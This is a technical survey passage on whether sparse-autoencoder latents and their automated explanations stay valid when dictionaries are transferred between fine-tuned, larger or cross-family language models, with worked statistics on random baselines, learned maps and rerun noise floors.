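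The scorer is given only an explanation and a passage, so its answer doesn't depend on which model the latent is in. If both models are tested on the same passages and the latent fires on the same ones in each, the score cannot change. The explanation test therefore adds information to the overlap measures only when the firing has changed, by showing whether the new firings fit the old label. For example, a "contracts" latent might start firing on more contracts, or it might start firing on recipes. The firing-set overlap could be the same in both cases, but the label would no longer fit in the second.

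### Labels that were already wrong

Some explanations are wrong before anyone moves the dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification tasks and looked for the single latent that best separated the two classes in each. They then had GPT-4o explain these latents. Several explanations had little to do with the task that the latent performed almost perfectly:

| Task | AUC | Explanation of the best latent |
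|---|---|---|
| Recognising Italy | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Recognising the United Kingdom | 0.978 | Professional roles, locations and organisations |
| Recognising clickbait | 0.967 | Events, activities or items in particular locations |
| Telling short texts from long ones | 1.000 | Mathematical or programming notation |

A high AUC shows only that the latent separates the prompts in that task, so the explanation may still be partly right. For example, the Italy latent's strongest examples might have been the names of Italian researchers, and the explainer might have described their profession but not their nationality. Even so, a user who relied on the explanation would not learn that the latent responds to Italy.

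A label that fits poorly in the source model may score no worse in the target. If an explanation scores 0.55 in both models, the drop is zero, but only because the label never fitted. Researchers should therefore report the source score as well as the drop, and could limit claims about labels surviving transfer to latents whose source explanation reaches some minimum score, such as 0.8.

Requiring a minimum score introduces its own bias. An explanation whose true score is 0.8 has a standard error of 0.04 on 100 passages, so some explanations will pass by luck and score lower on new passages even if the model hasn't changed. Choosing latents on one set of passages and scoring their explanations on another avoids this.

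### High scores for random dictionaries and random models

Korznikov and colleagues used explanation scores to compare trained dictionaries with partly random baselines. They sampled 200 live latents from each dictionary, had GPT-4o mini explain them, and ran a detection test with 100 passages per latent. The average score was 0.90 for a fully trained dictionary and 0.88 (0.87 in the abstract) for the baseline whose decoder directions had to stay near their random starting points. Each score comes from a single training run. They conclude that a high score does not by itself show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

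This comparison is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. A detection score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder in this baseline was still trained. A stricter baseline fixed the encoder directions at random values and trained only the firing thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. When Paulo and colleagues tested a TopK dictionary with entirely random weights, it scored 0.54 on detection and 0.55 on fuzzing, barely above chance. Explanation scores can therefore distinguish a trained dictionary from a completely random one, but not reliably from one whose decoder alone is held near random values.

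The baseline with random encoder directions is the most relevant to frozen transfer, because frozen transfer also uses encoder directions that were not fitted to the target model. Even if the transferred directions had no relation to the target model's features, new explanations might score above 0.7 for about 30% of latents. This is only a rough guide, because the baseline learned its thresholds, while a frozen dictionary cannot adjust its own.

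Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same kind of check to the language model instead of the dictionary. According to Korznikov and colleagues' summary, SAEs find features even in randomly initialised transformers, which have learned nothing. This can happen because a random transformer still turns different tokens into different vectors. A latent can therefore fire only on the word "contract" and have an accurate explanation, although the model has no concept of a contract.

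These results mainly weaken the evidence from new explanations. If a random dictionary or a random model can produce latents that are easy to explain, a high score for a target explanation in the target model is little evidence that anything transferred. A high score for the source explanation is harder to get by accident, because an explanation of one random firing pattern is unlikely to fit another. Such a score shows that the source explanation still covers most of the text that makes the latent fire.

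As with the other checks, a high score is not evidence of how the latent affects the output. If the source explanation describes only a superficial pattern, such as a single common word, a high score in both models shows only that the pattern still activates the latent.

### Labels carried over without a test

Some researchers assume that labels still fit after transfer. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO's 817 mathematics examples and used one SAE to compare layer 25 before and after. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Switching off the most-changed latents quickly lowered accuracy on mathematics problems, while switching off random ones did not. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes a small group of latents linked to particular abilities.

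They justify using the same SAE for both models by citing Gemma Scope for the claim that a latent usually continues to represent similar concepts after fine-tuning, but Gemma Scope did not measure this. Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 responses with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and reconstructed its activations with SAEs trained on the base model and others trained on the chat model. The base SAEs raised the model's loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but the gap in unexplained variance was larger. Both loss and unexplained variance measure the whole dictionary, so they can stay good even if individual latents exchange meanings.

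Lieberum and colleagues come closest to the cited claim when they try to explain why the two measures differ. They speculate that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and adds some chat-specific features that matter little for predicting the next token. They also report an earlier study's human ratings and simulation scores for individual latents in Gemma 2 9B, but these compare kinds of SAE rather than the base and chat models.

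The missing evidence matters less for Zhang and colleagues' main contribution, a score that predicts how much fine-tuning will change performance in different subjects. They calculate it using only the original model, by adding worked solutions to the prompt and seeing which latents change, so it doesn't require any label to stay accurate after fine-tuning. Of the 100 latents that changed most in this test, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. The score had a correlation above 0.7 with the actual changes in performance across subjects.

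Interpreting individual changes requires testing the explanations again after transfer. This also applies to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, which relied on stored explanations for the most disrupted latents, the ones whose labels most needed retesting.

### New explanations for models tuned around a dictionary

Miller and colleagues tested explanations in fine-tuned models, but they wrote new ones. They began with an existing SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, and trained it further on mathematics problems, using a penalty that pushed its decoder directions towards right angles with each other. They then inserted the SAE into the model so that all information passed through it, and fine-tuned the model on the same problems, keeping the decoder fixed but letting the encoder change. They did this at four penalty strengths, including zero.

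Llama 3.1 8B wrote explanations of 2,000 latents for each of the four models. The researchers told it to name the most specific concept the passages shared, such as a particular name or animal, and not to use descriptions like "mathematical" or "numbers". They then tested 300 explanations by giving Llama one explanation and five passages and asking which passage fitted best. It chose correctly in 37% to 47% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

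These percentages are not comparable with detection scores, for which chance is 50%. If the evaluator recognises the right passage in a fraction p of cases and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is

$$a = p + \frac{1-p}{5}$$

An accuracy of 37% then gives p = 21%, and 47% gives p = 34%. So, apart from lucky guesses, the evaluator used the explanations to identify the right passage in at most about a third of cases. The evaluator was a small model that had to answer without reasoning first, so a stronger one might have done better. Matching has an advantage over ordinary detection when the five passages are similar, because a vague explanation fits all of them and the evaluator has to guess.

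Miller and colleagues found no significant difference between the four penalties. They also report that the latents they discuss, including 12 for men's first names, had the same numbers in all four models. They conclude from this and the stable scores that their method does not cause unintended semantic drift.

The matching scores don't support the conclusion that the latents kept their meanings, because each explanation came from the same fine-tuned model it was tested on. The latents could all have swapped meanings during fine-tuning without changing the result. A percentage based on 300 explanations also has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so the test could miss a modest decline.

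The matching numbers are better evidence. If latent 4,071 responds to "Mike" under all four penalties, then varying the penalty probably did not change its meaning. But all four versions began with the same SAE and used the same mathematics data, so a change caused by fine-tuning could appear in all four. The comparison also leaves out the original Gemma 2 2B with its original SAE, and it covers latents the researchers chose because they could identify them. Testing for drift from the original would require explanations written for the original model and passages that activate the latents in the fine-tuned ones.

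### Reporting the drop in score

The most useful result to report is the drop in the source explanation's score. If e is the source explanation, and s(e, S) and s(e, T) are its scores on the source and target models' passages, the drop is

$$\Delta = s(e,S) - s(e,T)$$

Next to it should stand the target score of a shuffled explanation, which is the explanation of another latent chosen at random from the same dictionary. This gives the score that an unrelated label would get. The same drop can mean very different things depending on this baseline:

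| Source explanation on source | Source explanation on target | Drop | Shuffled explanation on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

The explanation that falls to 0.83 is still far better than an unrelated one, but the one that falls to 0.60 is barely better, so it no longer gives much information about this latent in particular.

Researchers have to measure the shuffled score because it can be well above 0.5. Suppose they test a mathematics fine-tune on a mixture of mathematics and web pages, and most of the sampled latents fire on mathematics. If the non-firing passages come mainly from web pages, the explanation "equations" will score well for many latents, including those that respond to fractions or geometry. Taking the firing and non-firing passages from the same kind of text reduces this effect.

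Measuring the drop in score for a single latent takes more passages than measuring the average drop across many. With 100 passages per model, a score of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.036. If the two models are tested on separate passages, the drop has a standard error of about 0.05, so a drop of less than 0.1 for a single latent could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error of the drop to 0.02 would take about 640 passages per model. The average drop across 500 latents has a standard error of only about 0.002 from the choice of passages. Researchers should also show the distribution of drops, because the average can be small even when a minority of labels have failed completely.

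Writing explanations for 500 latents in the source model, then scoring them on both models and a shuffled explanation on the target, would cost about $130 at the prices in the 2025 study of language-specific latents. The same test on all 65,536 latents in a dictionary would cost about $17,000.

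## What happens to latents carried by a learned map to a model of another size?

Many latents still fire on similar text after the transfer, but the dictionary reconstructs the new model's activations much less accurately. When Chen and colleagues moved a dictionary from the 2-billion- to the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, unexplained variance doubled from 21% to 42%. The map itself can cause some of that loss, so a latent that fails after transfer may still correspond to a feature in the larger model.

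### The maps and the transferred weights

Let x_S be an activation vector in the smaller source model and x_T the larger target model's activation on the same token. Chen and colleagues train one affine map in each direction:

$$T_\uparrow(x_S) = P_\uparrow x_S + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(x_T) = P_\downarrow x_T + b_\downarrow$$

They train the two maps together to minimize this loss, in which MSE is the mean squared error:

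$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow(x_S),\,x_T) + \mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow(x_T),\,x_S) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow T_\uparrow(x_S),\,x_S) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow T_\downarrow(x_T),\,x_T)$$

The terms without α train each map to predict the other model's activations. The terms with α, which the researchers set to 1, penalize the error from mapping activations to the other model and back. The researchers train the maps on 180,000 samples of web text, without special tokens. They pair a chosen layer of the smaller model with the layer of the larger model whose activations are most linearly related to it. In Gemma, this pairs layer 20 with layer 33. For the two Pythia models, training the maps took about 1% of the computation needed to train an SAE.

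The transferred dictionary maps an activation down, applies the original SAE, and maps the result back up:

$$\hat{x}_T = P_\uparrow\big[W_{dec}\,\sigma\big(W_{enc}(P_\downarrow x_T + b_\downarrow) + b_{enc}\big) + b_{dec}\big] + b_\uparrow$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives an ordinary SAE for the larger model, with these weights:

$$W'_{enc} = W_{enc}P_\downarrow, \qquad b'_{enc} = W_{enc}b_\downarrow + b_{enc}$$

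$$W'_{dec} = P_\uparrow W_{dec}, \qquad b'_{dec} = P_\uparrow b_{dec} + b_\uparrow$$

The firing rule σ stays the same, including any thresholds.

Suppose the source model has two-dimensional activations and the target three-dimensional ones. A "contracts" latent has encoder and decoder directions (0.6, 0.8) and no biases, and the maps are

$$P_\downarrow = \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad b_\downarrow = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad P_\uparrow = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad b_\uparrow = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

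| Part of the latent or dictionary | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| Encoder bias | 0 | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−1) = −1.4 |
| Decoder direction | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| Decoder bias | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

A contract has the activation (3, 4) in the source model and (5, 4, 0) in the target. The latent fires at 5 in both models (in the target, 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 − 1.4 = 5), and the reconstruction is exact in both.

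### What the map does to each check

If the larger model's third dimension marks Swiss contracts, the activation for one might be (5, 4, 2). The latent still fires at 5 and the reconstruction is still (5, 4, 0), so the dictionary cannot represent the difference. In general, the transferred encoder and decoder matrices have a rank no higher than the smaller model's width. Activation vectors have 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so at least 1,280 independent directions in the larger model have no effect on any latent.

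How much the lost directions matter depends on what they carry. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions and the shared space has 3,072. A round trip through that space kept 77% of OLMo's variance when all five models trained together and 73% when OLMo joined later, compared with at least 97% for the other models. The measure first rescales the activations so that all directions have roughly equal variance, so a space with three-quarters of the dimensions should keep about 75%. Without that rescaling, the lost directions may hardly matter. GPT-2 small is also three-quarters as wide as GPT-2 medium, yet mapping GPT-2 medium's activations to GPT-2 small's space and back raised GPT-2 medium's prediction loss by only 1.4%.

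A bias error affects every token. If training had set the first entry of b_↓ to −0.5 instead of −1, the "contracts" latent's value would rise by 0.3. On text about recipes, where the target activation is (−2, 5, 0), the value would go from zero to 0.3, and the latent would fire. A shift in the average activation after frozen transfer causes the same problem, but here the model may not have changed.

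Maps can also shrink activations, because the output of a least-squares map leaves out the variation it can't predict. Suppose a latent's value before the firing rule is normally distributed around zero, and the mapped version has 80% of the original variance. A firing rate of 0.1% would fall to about 0.03%. The round-trip penalty works against this shrinkage, but a drop in the firing rates of many rare latents is still a reason to suspect the map.

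Mapped transfer also slightly changes what the overlap checks test. A latent's activation in the target is f(P_↓x_T + b_↓), so the map works like a linear probe that predicts the source model's activation from the target's. High activation similarity shows that the larger model's activations contain the information in linear form, but not that the larger model uses that direction. The decoder depends on a separate map, so a latent can fire on the right text and still write in the wrong direction.

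Explanations of latents can also depend on a learned map. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses adapters to carry decoder directions from 1B and 4B models into the activation space of a 27B model, where a trained explainer describes them. A wrong explanation could therefore come from the explainer or the adapter.

### How much reconstruction is lost

Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of models. The last column of the table shows how much the larger model's loss rises when its activations go through both maps without any dictionary.

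| Source → target | Unexplained variance | Rise in loss, original dictionary | Rise in loss, transferred dictionary | Rise in loss, maps alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 17% → 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 11% → 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 21% → 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

The researchers give the limited rank as a partial explanation. It can't be the main one for GPT-2, where the maps alone raise the loss by 0.04 and the original dictionary raises it by 0.08, but the transferred dictionary raises it by 0.96. The downward map may store the larger model's extra information in directions that the smaller model rarely uses. The upward map could then recover it, which the round-trip penalty encourages, but a dictionary trained on the smaller model's own activations would discard it. One test would be to measure how well the original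 dictionary reconstructs the mapped activations before they are mapped back up.

The damage barely showed in firing counts. In Gemma, the average number of active latents per token fell from 77 to 75, and the share of dead latents rose from 1.5% to 3.5%. In Pythia, the share of dead latents even fell, from 5.2% to 2.9%.

### When the map fails but the feature exists

The clearest evidence of map failure comes from steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. Chen and colleagues made a vector for each of 20 European languages by subtracting a model's average activation on English from its average activation on that language. Steering with a model's own Greek vector produced Greek in 87% of responses from Gemma 2 9B and 85% from the 2B model. The 2B vector mapped into the 9B model produced Greek in only 4% of responses. Since both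 models have a working direction for Greek, the failure lies in the map. The mapped German vector worked almost as well as the 9B model's own, producing German in 83% of responses compared with 85%.

Languages that were more common in the web text used to train the maps generally transferred better. This is what the loss would predict. Failing to map a feature that adds a component of length 2 to one token in 10,000 costs 0.0004 in squared error per token, compared with 0.4 for a feature of the same strength on a tenth of tokens. A map can do well overall and still lose thousands of rare latents, including many with specific labels. (The larger model's own vectors are an imperfect standard, since for French the mapped vector worked 69% of the time and the model's own only 9%.)

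Chen and colleagues trained probes on a few latents of the smaller Pythia model and applied them unchanged to the same latents in the larger one. The probes worked reasonably well on most of the eight datasets, but badly on those about programming code and natural languages. Retraining the probes on the same latents restored nearly all the accuracy, so the latents still separated the classes, but at different activation levels.

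### Structural and semantic latents

To compare individual latents, Chen and colleagues use attribution correlation, which combines when a latent fires with its direct effect on the output. If y_t is the token that actually comes next after position t, and ℓ(y_t) is the latent's logit weight for that token, the measure for latent i is

$$A_i = \mathrm{Corr}_t\big(f_i(x_{S,t})\,\ell_{S,i}(y_t),\; f'_i(x_{T,t})\,\ell_{T,i}(y_t)\big)$$

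The logit weights are informative here because the map changes the decoder direction, which frozen transfer does not. If a latent fires identically in both models but all its logit weights change sign, its activation similarity is 1 and its attribution correlation is −1. Most latents scored much higher than they did with a random map. A minority did not transfer or seemed to reverse their effect.

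The researchers then sorted latents into structural ones, which respond to grammar or punctuation, and semantic ones, which respond to a topic. They had Gemma 2 9B rewrite each sentence five times, keeping its grammar and replacing its content words. For example, a sentence about Arizona's system creating "problematic asymmetries" became one about broccoli's texture causing "colorful duplicates". A latent counted as structural if it fired somewhere in the original sentence and in all five rewrites, and as semantic otherwise.

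In GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic latents made up most of both the best and the worst transfers. The results for Pythia and Gemma were similar. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific topics, while representing grammar in much the same way.

But firing rates could produce much of this pattern. The researchers point out that the maps fit frequent latents better because these latents contribute more to the variance. The sorting also favours frequent latents. If tokens were independent and sentences had 20 tokens, a latent that fires on 10% of tokens regardless of content would fire in all six versions 46% of the time, compared with 0.004% for one that fires on 1% of tokens. Comparing structural and semantic latents with equal firing rates would separate the two explanations.

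The sorting makes other mistakes. A latent for the word "But" counted as structural because every rewrite kept the word. All the rewrites of a sentence about a promotional code still mentioned a code or coupon, so a latent for discounts could also count as structural. A latent for words ending in "-bility" counted as semantic.

### Latents with a known function

Two latents in GPT-2 small appear to regulate the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next-token predictions. Such entropy latents fire strongly but write mostly in directions that barely affect which token the model predicts. Both kept these properties after a learned map transferred them to GPT-2 medium.

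Chen and colleagues also followed an attention-deactivation latent, which makes an attention head focus on the start-of-text token, effectively switching the head off. They removed the latent's contribution to the input of one head at a time and measured the change in attention. In GPT-2 medium, they found one head that the latent still helped switch off and another on which it had the opposite effect.

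This is weak evidence that the role survived. GPT-2 medium has over 200 attention heads after the layer where the dictionary applies, so a search could find a few that respond in either direction by chance. Testing random directions of the same length on the same heads would show how often this happens.

### Other model families and different tokenizers

Chen and colleagues used only pairs from the same family, with the same tokenizer. Models from different families often split text differently, so there may be no single pair of tokens to compare. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, align them as follows:

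1. Skip special tokens and whitespace, then compare the text of the next token in each model.
2. If the texts match, pair the two activations.
3. If they don't, add tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until the two sides match.
4. Pair the activations at the last token on each side.

If one model has "1989" as a single token and the other has "198" and "9", the method pairs "1989" with "9", where the second model has processed the whole number. The method aligned 992 of 1,000 texts completely for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and seven of the eight failures were conversations. *SharedSAE* extends the method to four models at once. With four models, 93% of the matches needed only one token from each model, and the few failures came from long strings of digits and scripts such as Khmer.

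The aligned positions amount to 91–93% of each model's tokens, so a latent that fires only on the first piece of a split word would seem to fire less often than it does, or even seem dead. Taking its highest activation over all the tokens in each match would avoid this. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) takes the highest activation over a whole passage, which removes the need for alignment but makes it impossible to tell whether a latent fires on the right word.

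Puri and colleagues mapped labelled Gemma 2 2B latents into GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama models. For 100 random latents, they ranked held-out passages by how closely the new model's activations matched the mapped latent. They measured average precision, which is high when the passages that activate the original latent come first. Average precision was 0.36–0.49 with a map restricted to rotations and reflections, but only 0.13–0.23 with ordinary linear regression on the same latents, models and text. Chance was 0.046. A researcher who tried only regression might have concluded that most of the features were missing.

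Rotations are not always better, however. *SharedSAE* also compared the two approaches, and a regularized regression did better throughout. Some pairs of models may not align well with any linear map. *One Adapter Pair per Model* screened candidate models by mapping their activations to Llama's and looking for the matching text among 4,096. The success rate was at least 90% for some models and at most 5% for the rest. The activations came from the middle of each model, so a model that failed might still align at another depth.

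Jiralerspong and Bricken use failed transfer as evidence that a latent belongs to only one model. They map its decoder direction from Llama to Qwen, or from Qwen to Llama, steer both models, and have a language model rate how similar the effects are. They score the latent as more exclusive when the effects are less similar. By this standard, the Greek direction would look exclusive to the smaller Gemma model, so the score needs support from a test that doesn't depend on the same map.

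*SharedSAE* most directly tests individual latents across families. It trained one dictionary on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, each with its own encoder and decoder, and then attached Gemma 3 1B. With only a linear map into Qwen3's activations, explained variance was 69% of what Gemma's own SAE achieved, but the median activation similarity with the Llama and OLMo latents was 0.72, and the median latent shared about 30 of its 50 strongest positions with them. Training a new encoder and decoder for Gemma raised explained variance to 98% of its own SAE's, but similarity rose only to 0.79 and the overlap to 32 positions. Poor reconstruction after mapping is therefore weak evidence that the latents fire on the wrong text.

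For 100 latents of the version trained on all four models, the researchers scored each label's clarity (how well it identifies the latent) and faithfulness (whether changing the latent has the effect described). Clarity was more consistent across models, with an average correlation between models of 0.91–0.93, compared with 0.37–0.46 for faithfulness. This dictionary was trained to make its latents agree across models, so a dictionary moved by a map alone may do worse on both.

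## How much would latents differ if the model had not changed?

The difference depends on what researchers redo. If they run the same model over the same text twice with a frozen dictionary, every check should show no change. But if they train a second dictionary on the same model from a different random start, as few as 30% of its latents may have a match in the first. A check's noise floor is the change it shows when the model's features have not changed.

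Each kind of transfer has its own sources of noise. With a frozen dictionary, the results vary with the text sample and with randomness in fine-tuning. Mapped transfer adds noise from training the map. Refitting adds noise from training the dictionary further, and training a new dictionary also adds noise from its random initialization.

### Reruns of the same fine-tuning

Fine-tuning involves chance, for example in the order of the training examples and the starting values of any added weights. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce slightly different models, and a frozen dictionary shows differences between them. Comparing a base model with a single fine-tuned version therefore doesn't show which changes would recur in another run.

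Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B to call software tools with four different seeds. Each run used 900 examples and 29 training steps. They applied frozen Qwen-Scope dictionaries at layers 14 and 22 to the last token of 500 passages. For every pair of latents, one from each layer, they averaged the product of the two activations, and they listed the 10,000 pairs with the highest averages for each model. The distance between two models is one minus the Jaccard overlap of their lists.

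They did the same for a second model and for two other training methods. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The last column of the table follows from the midpoints of the two ranges of distances:

| Model and training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Changes shared by two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, example answers | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 70% |
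| Llama 3.1 8B, example answers | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 73% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO (29 steps) | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 53% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 48% |

In the first row, the distance between reruns is more than half their distance from the base. Each run replaces about 305 of the base model's 10,000 pairs, which makes 610 changes if additions and removals count separately. Two runs' lists differ in about 370 places, so the runs share (610 + 610 − 370)/2 = 425 changes. If someone fine-tuned the model once and listed every change, about 30% of those changes would not recur in a second run.

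The DPO and GRPO models are about as far from each other as from the base. Chen, Le and colleagues treat these results as failures to detect a change, not as evidence that nothing changed, because all the runs could share a change of that size. The last column suggests that they do share one. If the reruns had only scattered at random around the base, with independent, normally distributed shifts, two of them would still share about 29% of their changes, because pairs close to the cut-off are easily replaced. The actual figures are near 50%, although something else common to all the runs could also have raised them.

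Hardware also added noise. Rebuilding a model's list on the same type of graphics processor gave exactly the same result, but rebuilding it on another type changed it about as much as a new seed did, probably because tiny rounding differences move borderline latents in or out of the top K. An earlier version of the study, which mixed processor types, counted how many of the four DPO models differed from the base more than any two reruns differed from each other. The count was zero after 12 steps, two after 29 and four after 60, which looked like an effect of longer training. When the researchers rebuilt everything on one type of processor, the counts were three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim.

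The text sample also limits what these distances show about individual latents. With 50 latents active on each of 500 tokens and 32,768 latents in the dictionary, the average latent fires less than once in the sample. The list of strongest pairs therefore mostly describes frequent latents. A larger sample would help, and repeating a check on a second set of documents would show how much the result depends on the choice of documents.

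The change may also have little to do with the trained dictionary. Chen, Le and colleagues replaced the dictionary's encoder with one that had random directions, a control based on the random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues. The model trained on example answers stood out from the differences between GRPO runs about as clearly as it had with the trained encoder. So the measure shows that the activations changed reproducibly, but not that any labelled latent changed its meaning.

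### What a given number of reruns can prove

If fine-tuning changes a model no more than a new seed does, the base and four reruns are five interchangeable models. A model is the odd one out if it is further from every other model than any of those others are from each other.

Only one model can be the odd one out. If A and B both were, then for any third model C, A would have to be further from C than B is, and B would have to be further from C than A is. Each of the five models has the same chance of being the odd one out, so the chance that it is the base is at most one in five. With k reruns, the limit is

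$$p \le \frac{1}{k+1}$$

This formula doesn't depend on the size of the gap. For the Qwen model trained on example answers, the distance from the base was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns, but four reruns can't give a p-value below 0.2. The six pairs formed by four reruns aren't independent measurements, because each run belongs to three of them. Reaching the conventional 5% level takes 19 reruns. Chen, Le and colleagues later trained 20, and all of them were further from the base than any two were from each other, which gives a limit of 1/21, or 4.8%.

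Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. After 29 steps, all four models trained on example answers were further from the base than all four DPO models. Eight runs can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and only two of those separate the runs this completely, so the probability of such a result by chance is at most 1/35. This shows that the two recipes have different effects, but it doesn't show that either differs from the base by more than chance. The recipes also differed in learning rate, so the training objective may not be the cause.

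The 1/(k+1) limit assumes that the base is interchangeable with the runs, which is somewhat artificial because every run starts from the base. The large gap and the replication on Llama are better evidence for a real effect than the p-value.

The limit restricts checks on single latents the most. If researchers compare each latent's firing in the base and in four reruns, and list the latents for which the base differs most from the rest, up to a fifth of the latents that fine-tuning did not affect could be listed by chance. That is about 6,500 in a dictionary of 32,768. With 20 reruns, the number could still be about 1,560. Reruns are therefore better for estimating how many latents changed than for identifying which ones did, unless a latent's change is far larger than the differences between its reruns.

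### Dictionaries trained from different random starts

Latent numbers don't correspond between a new dictionary and the old one, so researchers have to match latents by their directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and data, in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

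By this rule, two dictionaries with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, and two with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight.

A latent could be interpretable without having a match. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had an alignment of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. If the second dictionary had come from a fine-tuned model, a researcher might have concluded that fine-tuning had removed the feature.

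Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2 and chose one as a reference. They counted a reference latent as reappearing in another dictionary if some latent there had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 dictionaries. About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of those dictionaries, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

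The 30% and the 75% measure the same kind of quantity, because the average reappearance rate is also the share of latents that one dictionary can expect to have in common with another. But the two studies differ in several ways:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Feedforward network | Residual stream |
| Latents | About 131,000 | 16,384 |
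| Directions compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder |
| Average share matched | 30% | 75% |

The larger dictionary probably explains part of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries have a smaller share of their latents in common as both get larger. Requiring the encoder directions to match can also lower this share, but cannot raise it. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed several latents to have the same partner, but this explains very little, because both groups found that it gives nearly the same matches as one-to-one pairing. Applying both definitions to the same pair of dictionaries would show how much of the gap comes from the encoder requirement and how much from the models and dictionaries.

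The share of stable latents also depends on the firing rule. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents were stable in a ReLU dictionary, compared with 60–62% in JumpReLU dictionaries. The ReLU dictionary had about as many active latents per token as the TopK one, but it explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Raising K from 32 to 80 in TopK dictionaries lowered the stable share from 62% to 50%. With more training, the unstable share fell, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

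Stable latents do most of the useful work in these dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some stable latents and then four times as many unstable ones, to allow for the lower firing rates of the unstable latents. Removing the unstable ones had only a small effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents, and explanations of stable latents more often mentioned phrases. (When the researchers trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, even though explanations could still score well.)

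Many unstable latents seem to be different ways of dividing up the same part of the activation space. Their individual directions vary between dictionaries, but together they occupy a similar lower-dimensional region each time. In an artificial example, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 features in a single plane and gave another 80 unrestricted directions. Latents for the 80 features reappeared almost every time, while latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, even though the dictionaries found the plane. A missing match may therefore mean that the new dictionary has divided a group of related features differently, not that the model has lost a feature.

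### Training data and training time

The studies above keep the data and its order fixed, so they don't measure how much latents vary with the training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data while keeping the number of training steps the same. For Gemma 2 2B, under a strict matching rule, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its latents with one trained on 500 million, and a dictionary trained on 50 million shared 29%. The 50-million-token dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as the 500-million-token one, and the 5-million-token dictionary was only modestly worse.

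Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found a similar gap in training time. In a small transformer trained on an arithmetic task, reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between dictionaries with different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. Agreement reached an average cosine of 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. The random value was therefore about 0.30. It is this high because even random dictionaries have some similar directions when there are many latents and only 128 dimensions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting every such score next to its value for random dictionaries. It found cases in which reconstruction seemed to have converged while decoder similarity was within 1.5% of that baseline.

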